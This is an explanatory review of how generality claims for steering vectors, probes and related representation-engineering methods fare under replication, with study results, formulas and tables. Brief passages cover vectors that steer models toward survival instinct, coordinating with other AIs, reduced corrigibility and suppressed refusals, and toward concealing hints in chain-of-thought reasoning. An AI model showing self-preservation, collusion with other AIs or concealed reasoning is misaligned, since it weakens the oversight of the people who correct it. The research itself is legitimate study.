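# How generality claims in representation engineering hold up under independent replication

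## What does it mean to call a steering, probing or dictionary method general?

Representation engineering is a family of techniques for reading or changing what a language model does by working on its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. These techniques work while the model is running, whereas the more familiar ways to change a model's behaviour are to rewrite the prompt or retrain the weights, the parameters that stay fixed once training is over. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the area in *Representation Engineering*, and it grew fast. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers and counted over 100 from the previous year.

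Many of these papers demonstrate a method on a few concepts in a few models and then describe it as "general" or "universal". The wider claim sometimes holds, but later work has tempered the early enthusiasm. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) lists concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers among the things that make results vary. To judge a claim of generality, it helps to know how the method works and what it is supposed to generalise across.

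### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

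Most of the field assumes that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to word embeddings, which give each word a vector, and to early experiments with linear classifiers on neural network layers. Directions are harder to interpret inside a language model than in word embeddings, because many non-linear steps separate a middle layer from any word.

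### Steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

To build a steering vector, a researcher collects texts that show a concept and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. The usual recipe is the difference in means:

v = (average of h with the concept) − (average of h without it)

While the model generates text, the researcher then adds a multiple of this vector to the activation:

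h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α should make the behaviour more likely and a negative α less likely.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) made a steering vector from the difference between just two prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the differences over many contrasting pairs, and this has since become a standard method. The pairs are often questions with two answers marked A and B. If the desired answer is always A, the vector may capture the letter instead of the behaviour. The letter is then a confounder, a property that occurs alongside the concept in the training data. Wehner and colleagues therefore recommend randomising the order of the answers.

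A probe uses the same kind of labelled data to detect a concept. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes a score w·h + b from the activation h and classifies the concept as present when the score passes a threshold. Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights w and the offset b, but the difference in means can also serve as w.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a separate network with two parts, and it learns from a very large collection of activations. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

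f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the classic version, training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the values in f, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each position in f is a feature, with a direction (its column in W₂) and an activation value (its entry in f). A feature "fires" when its value is above zero. A person or another language model labels a feature only after training, by reading the texts on which it fires. A feature with a suitable label can then serve as a detector, or its direction as a steering vector.

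Generality means something different for a dictionary than for steering vectors and probes. Anyone with suitable examples can make a steering vector or probe for a new concept by repeating the same procedure. An SAE's features are fixed once it is trained, and nobody chooses which concepts they will represent. A user who needs a particular concept therefore depends on the SAE having a feature for it, and on that feature being labelled correctly and firing when it should.

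### The programme of 2023

Zou and colleagues described their approach as "top-down" transparency, in contrast to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from its neurons and circuits up. They divided the work into reading and control, and separated concepts, such as truthfulness, utility or emotion, from functions, their term for processes such as lying or power-seeking.

Their basic reading method, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), has three steps. The researcher first writes a prompt that brings out the concept, such as one asking the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a statement. For a function, one prompt tells the model to carry it out and another does not. The researcher then records the model's activations, by default at the last token. Finally, the researcher fits a linear model, usually by taking the differences between paired activations and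 finding the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component). The dot product of this "reading vector" with a new activation gives a score. Typically 5 to 128 examples are enough.

The simplest control operation adds the vector v to the activation R or subtracts it, giving R′ = R ± v. A second moves the activation further in whichever direction along v it already points, and a third removes its component along v.

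The paper also proposed four kinds of evidence. Correlation tests check whether the direction predicts the concept, including on data unlike the training data. Manipulation tests check whether adding or subtracting the direction changes behaviour. Termination tests check whether removing the direction reduces performance, and recovery tests check whether putting it back restores performance. Most of the paper's own experiments are correlation and manipulation tests.

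The paper also compares several ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how desirable a situation is, in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. Logistic regression gave the most accurate reading, but adding its direction to the activations hardly changed the model's output. The difference in means did best across the tests. A method that detects a concept well may therefore steer the model poorly, which is a reason to keep claims about detection and steering separate.

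The wide range of topics included honesty, ethics, risk, emotion, harmful requests, bias, factual knowledge and memorised text, but some were tested more thoroughly than others. Honesty was evaluated on several benchmarks, while the evidence for getting the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome consisted mainly of sample outputs.

### Five senses of "general"

In the narrowest sense, a method is general if it works across the inputs of a single task. A vector that makes a model more honest on the questions in a demonstration should also do so on new ones. Zou and colleagues wrote of a simple experiment with their honesty vectors, "In all cases, we successfully control the model to output honest statements," and illustrated it with a question about the world's highest mountain. There is reason to expect less consistent results on a larger set of questions, because the rule h + αv adds the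 same vector for every input, however much of the behaviour the model already shows. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition. The average effect can be good even if steering has no effect on some inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect.

Each concept gets its own vector or probe, so generality across concepts is a claim about the recipe for making them. A recipe is concept-agnostic if it is supposed to work equally well for any concept. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) offered a method for "arbitrary pre-specified concepts" and steered models towards programming languages, science subjects and Shakespearean English, among other things. In February 2026 the same four people published *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* in Science, this time with 512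 concepts in five classes. That is far more concepts than most papers use, but it is still a sample, and someone had to choose the classes. The 2025 paper also notes that the right steering strength varies with the concept and the model, so a user with a new concept has to do some tuning before the method works.

A vector or probe generalizes across prompts and settings if it works outside the setting where it was built, such as on a different dataset, with different phrasing, or in a conversation instead of a quiz. Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They derived truthfulness directions from three different sources of examples and took the similar results as "a strong indication of generalizability". Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, accuracy with these directions was 57% to 61%, compared with 47% for asking the model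 to rate each answer in words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the direction from one source reached only 49.6%, slightly below the 50.3% for the simpler method.

The choice of target can also make transfer results misleading. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) moved vectors between datasets and between kinds of cue in the prompt, and found that the effect depended mainly on where the vector was applied and much less on where it came from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from every dataset worked on the GPQA benchmark, but steering was not consistently effective on any other dataset. Testing transfer only to GPQA would therefore have made the vectors appear to generalise very well.

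A claim that a method is general across models is again a claim about the recipe, because researchers normally compute a new vector for each model. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) makes a claim of this kind. It reports two directions related to truth. One separates true from false statements of every kind tested, and the other reverses when a statement contains "not". This explained why probes trained only on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 families, and the paper calls it "remarkably universal". All of those models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the paper leaves larger ones as an open question. The conference abstract keeps the first version's sentence about universality word for word, but lowers the accuracy for realistic lies from 95% to 82%.

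UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the researchers behind the Science article could not try their method on closed commercial models but believe it would work with any open-source one. That prediction may well be right, but it goes beyond what they tested. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats generalizing from one model to others as a major gap in the field's reasoning, and proposes that researchers state in which respects they expect two models to correspond.

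The last and most ambitious sense is a claim about what the model represents, inferred from its behaviour. Zou and colleagues made such a claim when they wrote of a "consistent internal concept of truthfulness". They reasoned similarly about bias. A vector derived only from examples of racial stereotypes also reduced assumptions about gender and occupation, which they took to suggest that the model has a more unified representation of bias. The vector might instead make the model more cautious about social categories in general, and the behaviour alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

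Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) expressed this doubt mathematically in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a steering vector v with a small strength α changes the model's output by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. If J sends some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well. Successful steering therefore cannot identify one direction as the model's own representation of the concept.

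They also ran experiments on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. For each trait they built one vector from the difference in means and another from principal components. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions (cosine similarity between −0.54 and 0.32), yet the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on automatic ratings of the trait. The experiment is weaker evidence than the algebra because it compares one steered text with another, so the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect. That seems possible where the two vectors had negative cosine similarity. The algebra is itself an approximation that is most reliable at low steering strength. Still, anyone who infers a representation from steering alone now needs to justify that inference.

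### Measures of success

For a detector, the basic measures come from counting four outcomes. Suppose that 100 texts out of 1,000 contain a concept, and a probe produces these invented results:

| | Probe reports the concept | Probe reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present (100 texts) | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Concept absent (900 texts) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

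The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the probe misses, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. (Many papers prefer to report recall, which is one minus this rate.) The false positive rate is the share of other texts that the probe wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is 91.5%, but a probe that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

Unlike these two rates, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it does not measure how many cases a detector misses at the threshold used in practice.

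Steering has no natural count of successes and failures. One common measure is steerability, the slope of the target behaviour against steering strength. A negative slope means that the vector shifts the behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended. In other studies, people or language models rate the steered text.

None of these measures addresses generality across concepts unless a study also reports concept coverage, the share of concepts on a preset list for which the method meets a stated standard. For example, if a probing method has an AUROC of 1.00 on 35 concepts and 0.67 on another 15, its average is 0.90. If the standard is an AUROC of at least 0.90 for each concept, its coverage is 70%, and the average alone does not reveal the 15 failures. The list has to be fixed before the experiment because researchers could otherwise drop the concepts that did not work without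 reporting them.

### Kinds of replication

An exact re-run uses the original code, data and models to check whether they produce the same numbers. A re-implementation uses new code written from the published description, so it also tests whether that description was complete. Neither is much of a test of generality, because both use the original concepts and models.

An extension tests generality by keeping the method and changing what it is applied to. For example, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) followed the published procedure for contrastive activation addition on refusal in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If an extension fails, the original results do not carry over to the new setting, but they may still be correct. Other re-tests replace one step of the procedure to find out what was responsible for a result.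 In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) did this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and partly rebutted an earlier negative finding by changing how they selected and labelled the features.

A good deal of re-testing appears in papers that propose a rival method. For example, Beaglehole and colleagues ran LAT as a baseline for detecting hallucinations. On one benchmark it reached 77% accuracy, compared with 94% for their own best detector. They had no part in the 2023 work, so the test is independent in the usual sense. But their method learns from labels, which LAT was designed to work without, and a team has more reason to tune its own method than a competitor's.

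Follow-ups by the original authors benefit from knowledge of the details that make a method work, but they may also repeat the same choices of data and scoring. The Science article therefore does not count as independent confirmation of the 2025 paper. An independent replication, in the strict sense, comes from people who took no part in the original work. Few of the studies below are exact re-runs, and each has a note on whether its authors overlap with those of the work it tests.

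## Does a steering vector work on every input and prompt?

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) began as an attempt to make steering more general. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* criticised the earlier two-prompt method for working inconsistently across behaviours and prompts, and averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. (Later papers often cite it as Rimsky et al., because its first author, Nina Panickssery, then published as Nina Rimsky.)

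Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. The steering vector is the mean activation at the first set of letters minus the mean activation at the second. Because the two versions of a question differ only in the last letter, the subtraction should remove whatever the question contributes and leave the behaviour. When the model responds, the researcher adds the vector, multiplied by the steering strength α, at every token after the user's prompt.

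The paper covers seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 50 new test questions for each. In the larger model, the answer that shows the behaviour had these average probabilities:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted (α = −1) | No steering | Vector added (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to its goals) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
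| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopia (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven vectors worked in both directions. Adding the seventh, for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer. This may be noise, since there were only 50 questions, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that CAA can "consistently steer" all the tested behaviours. The researchers also had the smaller model write free text, which GPT-4 rated. At a strength of 1, five vectors moved the ratings as intended in both directions. Adding the refusal vector changed nothing, and subtracting the coordination vector raised the rating from 0.26 to 0.58.

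These are all averages, so even the rise from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility could include questions that moved in the wrong direction.

### Steerability, one input at a time

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the individual questions. None of them had worked on the CAA paper, so their study is an independent extension of it. They used 40 datasets, mostly from a collection of questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions per behaviour. The behaviours include religious and political views, personality traits, an interest in music and a desire for power. They drew three datasets at random from each persona category, which kept them from favouring behaviours that steer well. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat, as in the CAA paper, and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

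Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score, the logit. Tan and colleagues measured how far the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁺, was ahead of the other answer, y⁻, at steering strength α:

m(α) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

They did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line by least squares. The slope of the line is the steerability. These strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope simplifies to

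s = (1/7) Σ α·m(α)

A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of strength adds 2 to the target answer's lead, which multiplies its odds against the other answer by about 7.

The steerability of a whole dataset is exactly the average of the steerabilities of its inputs. Large effects on some inputs can therefore hide failures on others. Take an invented dataset of 100 inputs, 60 with a slope of +2 and 40 with a slope of −1:

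(60 × 2 + 40 × (−1)) / 100 = 0.8

The dataset's steerability is positive, yet the vector steers 40% of the inputs backwards.

### Inputs steered backwards

In the real datasets, too, Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes for every behaviour, including negative ones. In several datasets the vector steered almost half of the inputs backwards, which they call "anti-steerability". Results were better for some behaviours, such as accepting a new goal that is no more or less dangerous than the old one. For those behaviours, most slopes lay around a high median, although they still varied a lot.

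The first version of *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* includes an example from the dataset on willingness to use physical force for benevolent goals. The prompt asks whether the model would say, "It's never right to use violence for a greater good." A model willing to use force should answer No. But the slope was negative, so adding the vector made No less likely relative to Yes.

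A backwards shift does not always change the answer. If the target's lead falls from 3.0 to 2.8, the target is still the more likely answer, but the input counts as steered backwards. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would push about half of the inputs each way, so a backwards rate near 50% means that the vector is no better than chance at moving an input in the right direction.

A poor choice of layer or steering strength could have caused some of these failures. Tan and colleagues searched again for the best layer on the datasets with the worst results, and almost all of them had the same best layer as before. Changing the range of strengths also made little difference to the overall pattern. Other explanations they suggest are that the datasets may be too small or of low quality, that the model may not represent some behaviours as a direction, or that what people regard as one behaviour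 may be several inside the model.

### The answer format as a confounder

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues grouped the inputs by whether the target answer was A or B and, in the persona datasets, also by whether it was Yes or No. The average slope often differed greatly between groups. Models were generally easier to steer towards Yes than towards No, which fits the example about violence. Neither A nor B was consistently easier to steer towards. For instance, B was easier in the dataset on accepting a neutral new goal, and A was easier in one of the datasets on self-awareness.

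This happened even though the researchers had randomised the order of the answers, as Wehner and colleagues recommend. Randomisation makes each letter the target equally often, so a simple preference for one letter should cancel out of the steering vector. But the effect of adding the vector can still depend on which letter is the target. Correcting for a model's usual preference for one letter doesn't help either, because that changes the target's lead before steering but not the slope.

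This kind of bias can also produce the two clusters of slopes that Tan and colleagues saw in several datasets with low steerability, including the one on myopia. A vector that only makes the model more likely to answer B would move it toward the target on the half of the questions where B is the target and away from it on the other half, so the average effect would be close to zero.

The format explained much of the variation in some datasets. In many others, most of the variation remained unexplained, so there may be other unidentified confounders.

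### Changing the system or user prompt

In practice, people will use a steering vector with prompts that differ from those used to build it. Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors still work then by adding instructions for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put the instruction either in the system prompt, which sets general rules for a conversation, or at the start of the user's message. They built some vectors from neutral prompts and tested them with an instruction in the user's message. They built others with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested them with a user's message that discouraged it, or the reverse.

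Vectors that worked well in their original setting usually worked well in the new one. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability in the original and new settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A rank correlation only compares orderings, so it would be just as high if every vector had lost half of its effect. The average effect was smaller in the new settings, especially in Qwen.

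To see what made transfer harder, the researchers divided each transferred vector's slope by the slope of a vector built in the new setting. The more the unsteered model's behaviour differed between the two settings, the lower this ratio tended to be, though the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). If this pattern holds more widely, it would be a problem for practical use, because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

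Datasets that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, but they tested only one method in a few models. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models and found that the methods' effectiveness varied substantially. Tan and colleagues also used only multiple-choice questions, and their 40 datasets are few compared with the hundreds of concepts in some later tests.

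### Signs that a vector will work

If steerability depends on the dataset, it may be possible to tell from the examples whether a vector will work. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the datasets that Tan and colleagues had used. The two teams do not overlap, although Braun and Tan both contributed to a critical review, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024). According to the review, developers mostly test steering methods on datasets made for those methods, which makes the methods hard to compare.

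Braun and colleagues first tried to improve the vectors by changing the prompts used to build them. They made seven types of prompt by combining three elements: an answer letter at the end of the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500.

Every type of prompt produced a positive effect when averaged over all the datasets. The original CAA finding that steering shifts the average answer in the intended direction on many behaviours has held up well. But steering had the opposite effect on about a third of all inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. In the six least steerable datasets, the share was about half, and the average effect was negative with some types of prompt. No type of prompt was clearly better than the others.

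For the same behaviour, vectors built from different types of prompt often differed considerably (cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86), yet they performed about equally well. This agrees with Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many directions can steer a model equally well. Chance differences between samples cannot explain why the vectors differed, because vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 examples with the same type of prompt were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.99).

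Two properties of the examples did predict success. Each pair of examples has its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The first property is how closely the differences agree in direction. The average describes them well if most point in a similar direction, but it may describe hardly any of them if they are scattered.

The other is separation. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the averages of the two classes, those with the behaviour and those without it. They then measured how far apart the classes were relative to their spread:

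d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two classes' averages along this line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap between the classes, while standard deviations of 2 give a d′ of 1 and heavy overlap. Datasets with more agreement and better separation had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved backwards.

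Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the analysis and finds that both relationships are statistically significant. It uses the same model and datasets, so it does not confirm them independently. It also illustrates how two classes can overlap along the line between their means while another linear classifier separates them fairly well. A probe could then detect the behaviour even though the difference in means is a poor steering vector.

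An independent test on newer models came from Bhattarai and Alhanai, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They used 38 datasets (26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety) and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each dataset and layer they compared the slope with four measures:

- The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes.
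- Mean alignment is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs, much like Braun's measure of agreement.
- Manifold capacity is higher when the classes remain separable after a random projection into fewer dimensions.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences between pairs really occupy.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
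|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The last column is the most relevant for predicting which behaviours will steer well, because it removes the differences between layers and leaves those between datasets. With a correlation of 0.74, the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for a little over half of the remaining variation (0.74² ≈ 0.55). The ratio is therefore a useful warning sign, but many individual predictions based on it will still be wrong.

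The length of the steering vector may also explain part of the correlation. A longer vector changes the model's activations more at the same strength, and its length also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. However, mean alignment ignores length and predicts steerability almost as well, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

To study why separation would predict steering success, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. Each activation was a multiple of this direction plus a random selection of other features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction, and only −0.33 with the number of other active features. This suggests that steering often fails because the examples give a poor estimate of the right direction.

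Braun's thesis instead favours the explanation that one fixed direction is too simple to capture how the model represents some behaviours. Better examples could correct a poorly estimated direction, but a behaviour without a single direction would need another steering method. The artificial data cannot show which explanation is right because every concept in them was designed to have one true direction.

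### Where the vector comes from and where it is used

All three of these studies of separation took the examples for building a vector and the questions for testing it from the same dataset, as did Tan and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen. When steering fails in such a design, the cause could be a bad vector or test questions on which any vector would work poorly.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues separated these possibilities in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026). They studied only whether a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, mentions a hint in the prompt. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example by attributing that answer to a Stanford professor. Earlier work by Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots had reported that steering could make a model disclose such a hint in up to 46% of the cases where it otherwise did not,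 with side effects below 5%.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues used a stricter measure. They took the share of responses that began to mention the hint under steering and subtracted the share that stopped mentioning it. With the professor hint on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 22% of Gemma 3 12B's responses improved and 16% got worse, a net gain of 6 percentage points. With a hint about how to exploit the grader, about 15% changed in each direction, so the net effect was close to zero, although counting only the improvements would have made the vector look useful.

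Steering worked reliably in only one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B. With the professor hint, its net gain was 26 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 10 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Gemma 3 4B showed almost no effect on any of the three datasets, and Qwen 3.5 9B showed only a small gain on GPQA. How the vector was built made little difference. Four methods, including one whose target text mentioned no particular hint, gave gains of 24 to 28 points for Gemma 3 12B on MMLU.

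The finding that a vector's origin matters less than where it is applied rests on two comparisons. A vector's effect in a new setting correlated strongly with the effect of a vector built there (0.87 across kinds of hint and 0.97 across datasets). It correlated only weakly with the same vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22), a correlation that should have been high if the vector's quality were decisive.

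These last two correlations are too high because both measurements used the same test questions and the same unsteered responses. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. Much of that drop came from the smaller samples. After a correction for sampling noise, the results were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the correction is imprecise for the kinds of hint.

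If this pattern holds for other behaviours, the measures of agreement and separation may have limited use for predicting transfer, because they describe only the examples used to build a vector. The evidence so far covers one behaviour and three fairly small models, and a single language model judged all the responses without a check against human ratings. The researchers also used probes that had overfitted their training data to choose a separate layer for each setting, so some of the apparent differences between datasets may be differences between layers.

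## How many concepts can a "universal" steering method steer?

Each steering vector may fail on some inputs, but the recipe for making vectors could still work for nearly every concept. The Science article *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* tested its recipe on 512 concepts, about as many as AxBench, another large steering benchmark. They fall into five classes of roughly 100 concepts each:

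- fears, for example of marriage, insects or buttons
- love of a place, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace
- experts, such as a medievalist
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused

MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes the method as applicable to "any general concept", a broader claim than the "toward universal" in the article's title. The researchers also tried other uses, such as suppressing refusals and translating Python into C++. But the 512 concepts are all characters or attitudes that a model can adopt, so even a perfect score on them would not establish that the method works for other kinds of concept.

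*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) re-tested the method on the same 512 concepts. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the method scored 49.3% with the original choice of token and 94.8% with the paper's improvements.

### How a Recursive Feature Machine finds a direction

The method relies on an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which Beaglehole and colleagues had already used in their 2025 paper. An RFM learns to predict from an activation whether a concept is present, then finds the direction that most affects this prediction. Researchers run it separately for each concept and layer.

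The training prompts ask the model for its thoughts on general statements, such as "Truth is objective." Half of the prompts start with a prefix that evokes the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The researcher records one activation xᵢ from each prompt and labels it yᵢ = 1 if the prompt has the prefix and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The predictor compares a new activation z with the training activations. It measures their similarity with a function called a kernel:

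K(x, z) = exp(−(1/L) √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

The square root is the distance between the activations x and z. The similarity is 1 when x and z are identical and approaches 0 as the distance grows, and the number L determines how quickly it falls. The matrix M determines how much each direction contributes to the distance. At first M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities:

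f(z) = α₁K(x₁, z) + … + αₙK(xₙ, z)

Kernel ridge regression finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations, α = (𝐊 + λI)⁻¹y, where 𝐊 is the table of similarities between all pairs of training activations and λ is a small number that limits overfitting.

Next, the algorithm computes the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at each training activation. This is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and the average of these matrices is the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

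M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The AGOP replaces the old M in the kernel, so differences along directions that mattered for the prediction count for more. The algorithm then refits the regression and repeats the cycle a few times.

The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final M. This is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

vᵀMv = (1/n) Σ (∇f(xᵢ)·v)²

The vector v is the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive, on average, to changes in the activation. Suppose, for example, that there are only two gradients, (2, 0) and (1, 1). The top eigenvector is then about (0.97, 0.23), which lies between them but closer to the longer one. Both v and −v maximise the expression, so the researcher chooses the sign that makes projections onto v correlate positively with the labels.

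If the predictor were linear, with f(x) = w·x + b, every gradient would equal w and the RFM would give the same direction as a linear probe. Any advantage over a probe would come from cases where the gradient varies. The method still steers by adding a fixed vector, as contrastive activation addition does, but at nearly every layer instead of one. According to UC San Diego, finding the patterns for a concept and steering with them took less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

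### The effect of the token

The training prompts all end with the same four tokens, which the chat format uses to begin the model's answer: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The original method took activations at every layer from the marker that closes the header. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried each of the four tokens and developed a rule for choosing among them.

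Their rule uses attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. At each layer, a token distributes weights that add up to 1 over itself and the tokens before it. The researchers reasoned that a token with more weight on the prefix probably carries more information about the concept, so for each layer they picked the token with the highest total attention to the prefix in any of the training prompts. They could not test every combination, because choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² possibilities.

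The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column also includes a change to the training labels, described below.

| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker (original) | Line break | Token chosen by attention | Attention and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Love of a place | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
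| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

With the original token, the method was close to perfect on moods but failed on most of the questions about fears, a larger difference between classes of concept than a "universal" method should show. Most of the failures on fears disappeared when the researchers took the activations from a token two places earlier. A vector may fail to steer a model because of a poor setting, so the failure is weak evidence that the model has no usable direction for the concept.

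No single token was best for every class. Using the best token for each class, if it were known in advance, would have averaged 73.5%, not far below the attention rule's 78.2%. The rule's advantage was clearest for experts, perhaps because it can use different tokens at different layers.

The rule also requires a choice about how to combine attention across prompts. Averaging the attention over all prompts instead of taking the highest value lowered the overall score from 78.2% to 73.1% and the score for love of a place from 77.9% to 52.7%.

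The token mattered more than the algorithm. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the comparison with four simpler ways of finding a direction:

| Way of finding the direction | Original token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Principal components | 40.9% | 73.8% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% |

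The RFM outperformed the difference in means by 7 percentage points with the original token and by 4 points with the better one. Changing the token improved the difference in means by 32 points, so comparing an RFM at a good token with a difference in means at a bad one would greatly overstate the RFM's advantage.

### Soft labels and the choice of layers

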